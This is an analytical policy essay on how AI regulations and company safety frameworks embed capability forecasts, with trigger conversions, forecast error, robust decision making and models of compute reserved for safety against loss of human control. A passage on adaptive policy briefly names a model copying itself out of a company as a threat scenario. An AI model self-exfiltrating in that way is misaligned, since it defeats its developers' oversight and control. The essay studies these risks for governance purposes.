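The EU AI Act takes effect in stages over several years. Its main duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring or education, were due in August 2026, a year after those for general-purpose models. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The delay did not affect the separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, so it is weak evidence about how the EU views catastrophic risk, but it does show that an authority can misjudge its own lead time. The EU had assumed that experts would finish the standards before companies had to meet them, an assumption much like Anthropic's about ASL-4.

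The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft in the US Congress. According to the news outlet Transformer, it would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. That delay gives officials time to hire experts and write sensible rules if progress is slow, but if progress is fast enough to need a limit, much of the growth may happen before the government can require one. A law could avoid part of this trade-off by starting its simpler duties first. California's incident reporting began about three months after the governor signed SB 53, so that kind of duty does not need 18 months of preparation.

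The rate of capability growth is a poor basis for judging reporting deadlines. Models hardly improve in the 15 days that SB 53 allows, but a harmful event can begin and end in that time. The deadline makes sense only if harm develops slowly or officials need the report mainly to learn from the incident. SB 53 shortens the period to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but this protects people only if the developer recognises the risk quickly.

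In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers be required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Unlike a start date, this wait would itself slow progress. It would limit each company to at most about four to six such generations a year, however fast AI-assisted research became. If a new generation would otherwise take four weeks, as in OpenAI's example of a fivefold speed-up, the wait would make each cycle three to four times as long.

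The proposal still depends on a forecast of how long testing will take. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed about a month for a full assessment, and OpenAI took 25 days to settle Astra's cyber rating, so 60 to 90 days should be enough for such tests. It would not have been enough for the 2025 biology trial, whose laboratory work alone ran from June to August and still gave ambiguous results. A fixed wait would give evaluators time to run the tests they already have, but they would have to develop slower or better tests before the wait began.

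## Comparing the forecasts of different policies

It is hard to tell from their wording whether a threshold of 10^26 operations should take effect before or after a fivefold speed-up in research. An analyst can compare such unlike triggers by putting them on one scale:

1. Choose a common measure, such as the calendar date, METR's time horizon or the ECI.
2. Convert each trigger to a range on that measure.
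3. Choose one trend for how fast the measure rises, and use it for every rule.
4. Read off the range of dates on which each trigger would take effect.

### Converting triggers to one scale

Dates are the easiest to read, but they change whenever the trend does. Time horizons are more concrete, but long ones are hard to interpret. METR (2026) points out that its tasks are self-contained, but most human projects that last months require collaboration, so it is unclear what a three-year time horizon would mean. The ECI avoids this problem. Epoch AI scales it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

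When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon, but that ratio may not be stable. Epoch AI estimates that progress in 2024 accelerated by 90% on the ECI but only 40% on the time horizon. If both estimates are right, the number of points per doubling rose by about a third (1.9/1.4 ≈ 1.36). A cautious conversion therefore allows for 3.7 to 6.8 points per doubling.

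The trend is also uncertain. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, put growth at 15 points a year. METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether progress had accelerated, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate with all developers included was 1.4 times. Multiplying 15 points a year by 1.9 and 1.4 gives 28.5 and 21 points a year. The higher figure may be too high, because the August trend may already include some of the acceleration.

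Two proposals show how the conversion works. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) suggests that companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, LessWrong, 2026) proposes a trigger on the ECI itself. The table below starts from GPT-6 Astra's ECI score of 169 in September 2026 and assumes that Astra had a time horizon of 16 hours.

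| Trigger or allowance | Conversion | Result on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 retesting interval, a fourfold rise in effective compute | 10 to 13 points per tenfold rise | 6 to 8 points of progress |
| Time horizon of two months, from the May 2026 critique of OpenAI's framework | 4.4 doublings, at 3.7 to 6.8 points each | A score of 185 to 199 |
| Nine-month delay before using a model for research | 15 to 28.5 points a year | 11 to 21 points of progress |
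| ptd's proposal | None needed | A score of 205 |

The first row assumes, as the AI Futures Project does, that each tenfold rise in effective compute adds the same number of points. If scores rise by 15 points a year, each tenfold rise adds 13 points when effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, and 10 points when it grows 35-fold.

### How the errors combine

If a trigger corresponds to a score X, the best model now scores S, and scores rise by r points a year, the trigger takes effect after

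t = (X − S)/r years.

ptd's trigger would take effect in January 2029 if scores rise by 15 points a year, or in December 2027 if they rise by 28.5. Uncertainty about the starting score adds a smaller error. For example, Epoch AI's 95% interval for Gemini 3 Pro ran from 151.5 to 158.4, which is more than five months of growth at the slower rate.

If the errors in the gap X − S and in the rate r are independent and fairly small, they combine approximately as follows:

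(error in t / t)² = (error in gap / gap)² + (error in r / r)².

Suppose the gap is 36 points, give or take 9, and the rate is 20 points a year, give or take 6. These are errors of 25% and 30%, which combine to 39%. The trigger would take effect in about 22 months, give or take 8. For a trigger 10 points away, the same 9-point error would be 90% of the gap, so error in the conversion would matter far more than error in the trend.

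A revision in April 2026 shows both errors in practice. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. He had reduced his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the time horizon such an AI needs from three years to one. A calculation that starts from a time horizon of 16 hours and counts 2,000 working hours in a year shows how much each change matters.

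| Assumptions | Months to reach the required time horizon |
|---|---|
| Three years needed, doubling every 5.5 months | 47 |
| Three years needed, doubling every 4 months | 34 |
| One year needed, doubling every 5.5 months | 38 |
| One year needed, doubling every 4 months | 28 |

Together, the two changes bring the date forward by 19 months, which is close to his actual revision, although his model was more complicated. The new trend accounts for somewhat more of the shift than the new requirement does.

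Errors in the trend matter less for predicting which of two rules takes effect first. The two-month trigger would take effect between March 2027 and September 2028, and ptd's between December 2027 and January 2029. Although these dates overlap, the two-month trigger would come first at any rate of progress, because it corresponds to a score of 185 to 199 and ptd's to a score of 205. If Astra's time horizon was three hours instead of 16, the two-month trigger would correspond to a score of 194 to 215. That range includes 205, so a better estimate of the trend would not show which rule comes first.

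A rule's calendar date stays fixed when the trend changes. To compare such a rule with a capability trigger, an analyst therefore needs a good estimate of the trend as well as the conversion.

### Six rules side by side

The next table includes two recent rules. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold for AI research in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. A model crosses it when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to making models more capable, and estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

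In the table, S marks information from a source, and C marks a calculation or judgement based on it.

| Rule | Trigger | What it assumes about danger | Implied date | Assumed warning time | Confidence in the inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 training operations (S) | Models below the threshold stay fairly harmless (C) | Assumption fails between September 2026 and October 2027 (C) | About a year, for a review and a new statute (C) | Low (C) |
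| OpenAI, High for biology | Meaningful help for novices with known threats (S) | Novices gain dangerous help before experts can create new threats (C) | Models came close in June 2025 (S) | Long enough to add safeguards before release (C) | Moderate (C) |
| Anthropic, AI research | Progress twice as fast because of AI (S) | People can still control models at that pace (C) | October 2026 or soon after (C) | No fixed period (C) | Moderate (C) |
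| OpenAI, Critical for self-improvement | Superhuman research agent, or a fivefold speed-up for several months (S) | 15 to 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace stays controllable (C) | February 2027 to mid-2028 (C) | Three to six months (C) | Low (C) |
| Larsen and Dean's cap | January 2027 (S) | An intelligence explosion is close enough to justify a cap (C) | January 2027 (S) | One extra year (S) | High for the date (C) |
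| ptd's proposal | 205 ECI points (S) | Danger doubles every five points (S) | December 2027 to January 2029 (C) | Two to four months (C) | Moderate for the date, low for the danger (C) |

SB 53's dates assume that dangerous models needed 10^27 operations when the act passed and that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year. Confidence in these dates is low because the starting figure is invented. The dates for OpenAI's Critical threshold come from forecasts of when a superhuman AI researcher will exist, which is similar to that threshold but may not be the same.

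The dates for OpenAI's Critical threshold and ptd's proposal overlap, and nobody has established what score a superhuman researcher would get, so the table cannot show which would take effect first. It suggests that Anthropic's research threshold takes effect before OpenAI's Critical one, since progress normally has to become twice as fast before it becomes five times as fast. That order could reverse if OpenAI's other test, for a superhuman agent, were met first, or if the two companies measured progress differently.

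### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

Published forecasts offer a check on the forecasts implicit in these policies. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Members of the group gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

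They used several methods.

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
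| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only simulations in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several rely on the same data from Anthropic. In August, the group was also encouraged when three methods for predicting an Automated Coder gave similar dates, but METR's report led to a large revision less than three months later.

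The 1.7 figure in the last row comes from METR's estimates that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November, so the last method relies on simulations that were very unlikely under that model. If the all-developer estimate of 1.4 is closer to the truth, the same calculation (1.4^0.8) gives an AI effect of only about 1.3, and the case for such early dates is weaker. Outsiders cannot easily tell which estimate is closer, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

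Forecasts of this kind can also err on the late side. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) made a forecast for the software time horizon that already looked too conservative by early March.

The November forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. A successful pause would make the predicted dates wrong without showing that the forecasters had misjudged what was technically possible. The forecasts are therefore best for judging how soon a rule needs to be ready. For instance, if Congress enacted the draft SAFE AI Act in December 2026, most of its measures would take effect in June 2028, which is later than most of these methods predict for a superhuman researcher.

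### OpenAI's date of March 2028

OpenAI's date is later and has less published reasoning behind it. According to The Information, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted in autumn 2025 that the company would have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The 2028 system could set its own research questions.

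In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had achieved the first goal on time and was making strong progress towards the second. It also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Meeting the first goal is some evidence for the second goal's date of March 2028, but OpenAI assessed its success with its own measures, and agent-workdays measure how much AI the company uses more than how useful that AI is. A company can also make its own target more likely to be met by spending more on it, so March 2028 is not a neutral forecast.

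The target is for an AI that can set its own research questions, while the AI Futures Project's prediction of 2027 is for a superhuman researcher. The first may still be much worse than the second, so the two dates do not contradict each other. However, they imply different rates of progress, because the AI Futures Project expects the harder milestone before the target date for the easier one.

### Experts on biological risk

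*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute that tested a forecast more directly. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) about the risk of human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

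*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected models to reach that level only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 reached it in April 2025, a few months after the survey and before the institute published the results. The median forecast was more than five years too late. Also in April 2025, OpenAI forecast that severe biological risks would come soon. Its forecast was better than the experts', but the company also had private knowledge of its own models.

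The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found an error in the opposite direction, with forecasters overestimating how well novices would do in a laboratory trial of the tasks needed to produce a virus. The median forecaster expected 27% of the group with AI to complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. For the internet-only group, forecasters predicted 12% and the result was 7%. Superforecasters were more accurate than the biology experts. After seeing the results, most respondents slightly lowered their estimates of epidemic risk.

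Forecasters thus expected a high test score too late and practical help for novices too early. A rule triggered by the virology test would have taken effect years before most experts expected, when the trial found no clear benefit to novices. The trigger may still be a good one, because the test may better measure what models can do for people with training. But a policymaker who had relied on the experts' date would have scheduled safeguards several years too late.

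### Contradictions within one organisation

A company's policy conflicts with its leaders' public timelines if, on those timelines, the policy allows too little time for the work it requires. If leaders expect a capability at time T and the safeguards take M months to build, the company must start building them by T − M or be willing to stop development.

Anthropic faced a clear conflict of this kind in February 2026. Its leaders thought it might cross its higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky judged this too little time to build the required security without drastic measures. Anthropic resolved the conflict by changing the policy.

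The case against OpenAI is weaker. Its 2025 framework did not define the safeguards for Critical self-improvement, and its leaders aim to have an automated researcher by March 2028. As of December 2026, OpenAI had about 15 months to define and build those safeguards, if the researcher would reach the Critical threshold at all. That could be enough time for monitoring and stricter isolation, since OpenAI restarted its largest training run about a month after the July hack, but not for protection against the most capable states if that takes years.

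There are several innocent explanations for such conflicts:

- **Different authors.** The safety staff who write a policy may be less optimistic about progress than the executives who announce research goals.
- **Unlikely cases.** A company might expect an ability in 2028 and still write rules for a 10% chance that it arrives in 2027. A policy that prepares for an earlier date than its leaders predict is just being cautious.
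- **Later changes.** OpenAI published its framework in April 2025, about six months before it announced its research goals, so the framework could not have taken them into account.

The last explanation becomes less convincing each time a company revises its policy without resolving the conflict. The second explanation, caution, accounts for only some conflicts, because it cannot explain a policy that allows less time than the company's leaders expect to have.

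A company can also present the same evidence differently to different readers. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall speedup of more than a factor of two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

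Both versions can be accurate, but the difference matters because the threshold in Anthropic's policy is a factor of two. In November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. Whether it has depends partly on how much of the speedup AI must account for. METR's central estimate is roughly at the threshold if overall progress must double with AI as the main cause, but the 1.7 figure is still below it if AI alone must double the pace.

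### The proposal to spend 25% on safety at 205 points

ptd proposes that companies commit 25% of their computing power to safety by the time models reach 205 ECI points, and more as capabilities grow. The share comes from nuclear power plants, where ptd puts safety costs at about 20% to 30% of capital costs at the lower end.

The score comes from a comparison of disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, at $700 billion, and the damage from a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance at $3 billion to $6 billion. The best public model at the time of the hack scored 169. If every five points double the danger, damage on the scale of Chernobyl corresponds to a score of

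169 + 5 × log₂(700/6) ≈ 203, or 169 + 5 × log₂(700/3) ≈ 208.

ptd calls the assumption about doubling "heavily simplified and inaccurate". It treats danger as proportional to the time horizon, for which there is no direct evidence. With damage of $4.5 billion from the hack, the result would be 187 if five points quadrupled the danger and 231 if they raised it by half. At 15 points a year, those scores are almost three years apart. One hack is also a poor measure of the danger at 169 points, because its cost depended on how much money the exchange held and how well it defended itself.

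Even if the link to danger were sound, the trigger would allow little time. The AI Futures Model estimates that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks at about 210 points, five points above the trigger. At the rates used above, AI would gain those five points in two to four months. ptd admits that 25% so late is "obviously, not enough", but defends the proposal as a politically feasible precedent for stronger measures.

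The AI Futures Project's own numbers are also hard to reconcile. Scores would have to rise by about 31 points a year to go from 169 in September 2026 to 210 before 2028, which is twice the rate the group used in August. The group may now expect such an acceleration, or the estimate of 210 may be out of date. If the expected acceleration or the estimate is wrong, a fixed score will not adjust for the error.

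The effect of reserving 25% of computing power for safety depends on which other uses a company cuts. Lifland and colleagues combine a 25% minimum for safety with a 70% minimum for serving outside customers, which leaves at most 5% for improving capabilities. ptd's headline demand alone would leave up to 75%. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capability research before any limits apply, so it could meet ptd's demand without slowing this research.

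Safety spending might still help without a slowdown. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) modelled a company that takes the extra computing power for safety from customers. In one simulation, this reduced the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the best tested rule that also cut capability research. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including the initial 75%. The reduction also came from spending most heavily on safety early, which a trigger at 205 points would not require.

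A single score also hides differences between dangers. GPT-6 Astra had one ECI score, although OpenAI rated it higher for cyber than for biology or self-improvement. A trigger based on the ECI could therefore come too late for cyberattacks and too early for another danger. Lifland and colleagues propose using a measure like the ECI to adjust limits on computing power, preferably with some private benchmarks that developers cannot train for. But in the long term they prefer a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, or about 11% over a year. No ECI score corresponds to that ceiling, because two equally capable models can pose very different risks if one has better safeguards.

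## Testing policies against futures they did not expect

In April 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers forward by more than a year. If the new date is right, a rule scheduled around the old one would take effect too late. Drafters can try to forecast better, or they can ask how badly the rule would fail if the forecast were wrong.

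How likely a forecast is to be wrong and how much harm the error would cause are separate questions. A forecast with a 90% chance of being right is a poor basis for a rule if a disaster follows in the other 10% of cases, while even a coin toss does little harm if the legislature can correct the rule within a month. People can also agree about the consequences of an error when they disagree about its likelihood. Two legislators may disagree about whether dangerous models will soon take fewer than 10^26 operations to train, but both can see that SB 53 would exempt such models.

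### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method from RAND for finding plans that do reasonably well in many futures, instead of the plan that does best in the most likely one. It combines the search for load-bearing assumptions with computer simulation. Its aim, according to Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, is to make better decisions, not better predictions. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a cycle of four steps:

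1. The people responsible list their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts simulate each option in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the futures in which an option fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. They compare the trade-offs, look for changes that would make an option fail less often, and run the simulations again.

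RAND used the method for a water agency in Southern California whose 2005 plan had ignored climate change. The analysts tested the plan in 200 futures. In about 120 of them, total costs were at least 20% above the original estimate, which the agency counted as a failure. Six factors were uncertain, but high costs arose only when three conditions coincided, so the analysts would have missed the problem if they had tested each condition separately. The three conditions were at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less of that rain reaching the groundwater, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water.

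The analysts then tested an adaptive plan, in which the agency would take the same early actions, compare projected supply and demand every five years, and make corrections if the gap passed a set size. This reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version with some extra early investment, which failed in 25 futures. The method counts each future once, however likely it is, so these counts are not probabilities.

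The method can also show that a dispute depends on a single assumption. In 2007, Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, and two government bodies had estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that without the guarantee, a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions, including that one, and found that the guarantee saved money in most plausible cases. If the two bodies had assumed almost any other level of compensation, they would have reached the opposite conclusion.

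Both accounts come from the method's developers, so they are better evidence of how it works than of how often it improves decisions. Water supply is also easier to simulate than AI, since engineers know roughly how rain becomes groundwater.

### Deciding in advance when to switch

The water agency's revised plan is an adaptive policy, meaning that it specifies what observation will trigger a change. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013) proposes that planners commit to short-term actions and set up a framework to guide later ones. They identify when each action would stop meeting its goal and which actions could replace it. The result resembles a railway map, with several routes and marked places to change between them.

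The change has to begin early enough to take effect before the current action fails. For a compute threshold, the lead time is mainly the time needed to pass a new statute. If the computation needed to train a dangerous model falls by a factor of *a* each year and a new statute takes M years, lawmakers must start when the computation needed is still a^M times the threshold. For a threshold of 10^26 operations and a one-year delay, they must start at 3×10^26 if the computation needed falls threefold a year, and at 10^27 if it falls tenfold. In the invented example used earlier, dangerous models needed 10^27 operations when SB 53 passed, so at the tenfold rate lawmakers would have had to start on a replacement at once.

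A useful signpost is both early and reliable. A disaster caused by a model below the threshold would be reliable evidence that the threshold had failed, but it would come far too late. The amount of computation needed to reach a fixed score on a capability index changes gradually, so tracking it can provide earlier warning, though the estimates are noisy.

Company policies already contain some of this. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) finds that they have clear internal triggers but lack signposts outside the company and agreed next steps for when prevention fails. For example, existing policies have no explicit response to a model that copies itself out of a company but cannot improve itself. Mengesha did find an external trigger in Anthropic's proposals, which lets the company lower its safeguards if a competitor passes a capability threshold without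 such safeguards. This rule is adaptive, but it reduces protection when danger increases.

The slowdown proposals from Lifland and colleagues also form a kind of pathway. It starts with a temporary pause, which needs little preparation, then moves to limits on research and finally to a ceiling on risk. The later measures would be better if done well, but they need capable auditors and assessors. Moving from one measure to the next therefore depends more on whether institutions are ready than on what AI can do.

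### Five futures

The next table describes five futures that would test AI rules in different ways. For each, it gives the kind of embedded forecast that would probably fail first and an early sign outsiders could look for. These are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, not simulation results.

| Future | First forecast to fail | First visible signpost |
|---|---|---|
| Training becomes much cheaper | Proxy: large training runs identify dangerous models | A developer matches a leading model with a run below the legal threshold |
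| AI research speeds itself up | Lead time: safeguards will be ready before they are needed | Capability scores rise faster while AI does more of the research |
| Progress stalls | Timing: dangerous abilities will arrive soon | The best scores barely move for a year although training runs keep growing |
| Tests stop giving clear answers | Measurability: testers can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold | A developer adds safeguards because it cannot rule danger out |
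| Rivals ignore the rule | Order: developers under the rule will reach dangerous abilities first | A developer outside the rule releases a comparable model without the safeguards |

Some of these signs have already appeared. Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure about its training runs points to the first future, METR's assessment of faster progress at Anthropic to the second, and Anthropic's precautionary safeguards of May 2025 to the fourth. The futures can therefore occur together, and as with the water plan, a combination may do damage that none would do alone. For example, if research speeds up while test results become less clear, a company needs longer to decide whether to respond but has less time to do so.

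The sign that AI progress has stalled is the easiest to misread. Scores for released models could level off because companies were keeping their strongest models for internal use, and a government that relaxed its rules in response would do so at a dangerous time.

### Three rules in four futures

An example with invented numbers shows how a regulator's choice of rule can depend on how it handles uncertainty. The regulator could impose safety duties on every model above 10^26 operations, on every model above 10^25, or on models that fail a capability test. Each rule's loss in each future is its missed danger plus its needless burden, and the regulator considers one point of either equally bad.

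| Future | Probability | 10^26 line | 10^25 line | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training becomes much cheaper | 30% | 50 + 2 = 52 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| AI research speeds itself up | 30% | 30 + 2 = 32 | 15 + 10 = 25 | 15 + 5 = 20 |
| Progress stalls | 30% | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 14 = 14 | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| Tests stop giving clear answers | 10% | 10 + 2 = 12 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 60 + 5 = 65 |

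The example leaves out the future in which rivals ignore the rule. That future would not affect the regulator's choice if the rivals' models added the same loss under every rule, but it would matter if a stricter rule helped the rivals catch up.

A rule's expected loss is its average loss across the futures, weighted by their probabilities. For the capability test, this is 0.3 × (10 + 20 + 6) + 0.1 × 65 = 17.3.

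A rule's regret in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the best available rule in that future. If training becomes much cheaper, the test does best with a loss of 10, so the 10^26 line, with a loss of 52, has a regret of 42. A regulator using minimax regret chooses the rule whose largest regret across the futures is smallest.

| Measure | 10^26 line | 10^25 line | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
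| Regret if training becomes much cheaper | 42 | 20 | 0 |
| Regret if AI research speeds itself up | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Regret if progress stalls | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Regret if tests stop giving clear answers | 0 | 2 | 53 |
| Greatest regret | 42 | **20** | 53 |
| Expected loss, 10% chance of unclear tests | 27.0 | 22.1 | **17.3** |
| Expected loss, 20% chance of unclear tests | 25.3 | **21.2** | 22.6 |

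With the original probabilities, the capability test has the lowest expected loss but also the greatest regret, because it fails badly if tests become unclear. The 10^25 line is not the best rule in any of the four futures, but it is within 20 points of the best in all of them.

If the chance of unclear tests rises from 10% to 20% and the other three futures remain equally likely, the first result reverses and the 10^25 line has the lowest expected loss. The switch happens at about 18%, so the regulator only needs to judge whether the chance of unclear tests is above or below that.

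An analyst using robust decision making would also consider options beyond these three. Suppose the regulator starts with the test and switches to the 10^25 line once two independent testers report that they cannot rule out danger. Keeping the line ready adds three points of loss in every future, and the danger that gets through before a switch adds ten. This adaptive rule therefore loses 14 + 3 + 10 = 27 points if tests become unclear, and three points more than the test in every other future. Its greatest regret is 15 and its expected loss is 16.2, both lower than for any of the three simple rules.

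The advantage depends on switching quickly. If more than 15 points of danger got through before the switch, the plain 10^25 threshold would have the lower maximum regret. The calculation also assumes that the testers never raise a false alarm in the other futures.

### A regulator who must promise first

Unlike the regulator in the invented example, who is unsure what AI will do, the regulator in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) is unsure how productive safety research is. This regulator wants to promise that the risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, will never exceed a monthly ceiling. To keep a rival from overtaking, the regulator also wants to promise that no new level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The regulator has to commit before finding out whether safety research is productive. If it is, a short delay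 provides a lot of protection, but if it is not, staying under the same ceiling may require years of delay.

In the model, a company divides growing computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, that protects against all later models. The hazard, or rate of catastrophe per month, is

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and k is the danger of each step to a stronger model. Both grow with capability. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

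Gan takes the main figures from the AI Futures Project's worked example. In that example, going from an AI that automates software engineering to one that surpasses top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Gan fits the productivity of safety research to the project's judgement that outside risk assessment and government limits could reduce that probability to about 40%, and counts the fitted value as 1. At that productivity, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

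Under the decision rule, a promise counts as a guarantee only if it holds at every productivity the regulator cannot rule out. A short calculation gives the lowest productivity at which a policy could keep both promises.

1. Without safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling of 0.0492. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1.) The company therefore needs S to reach ln(57), or about 4.05.
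2. At the fitted productivity, S rises by at most about 0.236 a month, even with all computing power in safety research. Reaching 4.05 takes at least 17.2 months.
3. The company has 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay. It can succeed only if productivity is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57 of the fitted value.

This is a minimum, because a company that did only safety research would never build the final model. Gan therefore also tests a policy called "learn-then-replay", in which the company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. Since its computing power has quadrupled by then, capability research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the rest goes to safety.

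Learn-then-replay keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. Between 0.57 and 0.69, the paper neither finds a policy that works nor proves that none exists. At 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. That loss includes all the value in the first two years, because customers get no service until month 30. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, the version with the smallest loss would reduce the five-year value by only 4.1%, but would also leave an 8% probability of catastrophe.

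Gan also compares six simpler rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works, such as lower productivity or knowledge that partly stops applying to stronger models. Under each assumption, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. The last column is a new calculation from the paper's figures that treats the ten assumptions as ten futures.

| Rule | Fall in probability of catastrophe, main scenario | Range over ten assumptions | Greatest regret |
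|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | 58.6 points | 15.3 to 70.9 | 5.5 |
| Pause, with research computing moved to safety | 54.8 points | 20.8 to 67.8 | 9.9 |
| Minimum share for safety, taken from customers | 29.1 points | 7.4 to 43.7 | 31.4 |
| Use only older models for AI research | 6.8 points | −12.1 to 36.0 | 51.8 |
| Pause, with all computing for customers | 12.3 points | 6.4 to 16.7 | 57.1 |
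| Monthly risk ceiling | 10.5 points | −24.5 to 73.7 | 82.5 |

Minimum shares do best on this measure. The ceiling has both the best and the worst single result, and it can increase the danger. When safety research is weak, the company has to develop very slowly to stay below the ceiling, and the hazard accumulates over that time. After about 28 months at the ceiling, the total probability of catastrophe exceeds the 75% probability under full-speed development. When safety research is a quarter as productive as the fitted value, the ceiling delays development by 52 months.

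The regrets make the rules look somewhat better than they are, because Gan resets each rule to suit each assumption, which a regulator who had to commit first could not do. The regrets also leave out the cost to customers. If safety research achieves nothing, even the minimum shares raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with dangerous models.

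The results depend on several assumptions, the most important of which may be that early safety knowledge fully protects later models. If only half of it carried over, learn-then-replay would need a productivity of 1.07 instead of 0.69. Other assumptions are that computing power doubles every six months whatever the rule, that companies comply, that assessors can measure the hazard, and that the danger ends when the final model arrives. Slowing development to 36 months would lower the required productivity to 0.59 but raise the five-year loss from learn-then-replay to 43%.

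Lowering the 75% figure would not change the required productivity, because the hazard and the ceiling would fall in proportion. But nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these units, so a regulator cannot yet say whether it is above 0.69. The model is most useful for identifying this measurement as the evidence a regulator needs.

In a companion paper on dividing computing power, Gan reaches a different result about the same uncertainty. The regulator chooses fixed shares that minimize the greatest regret across 13 assumptions about safety research, with a limit on what customers may lose. Not knowing how productive the research is makes little difference in the main comparisons, where the regret is at most 0.15 percentage points. If safety research also advances capability, however, the greatest regret is about five or six points.

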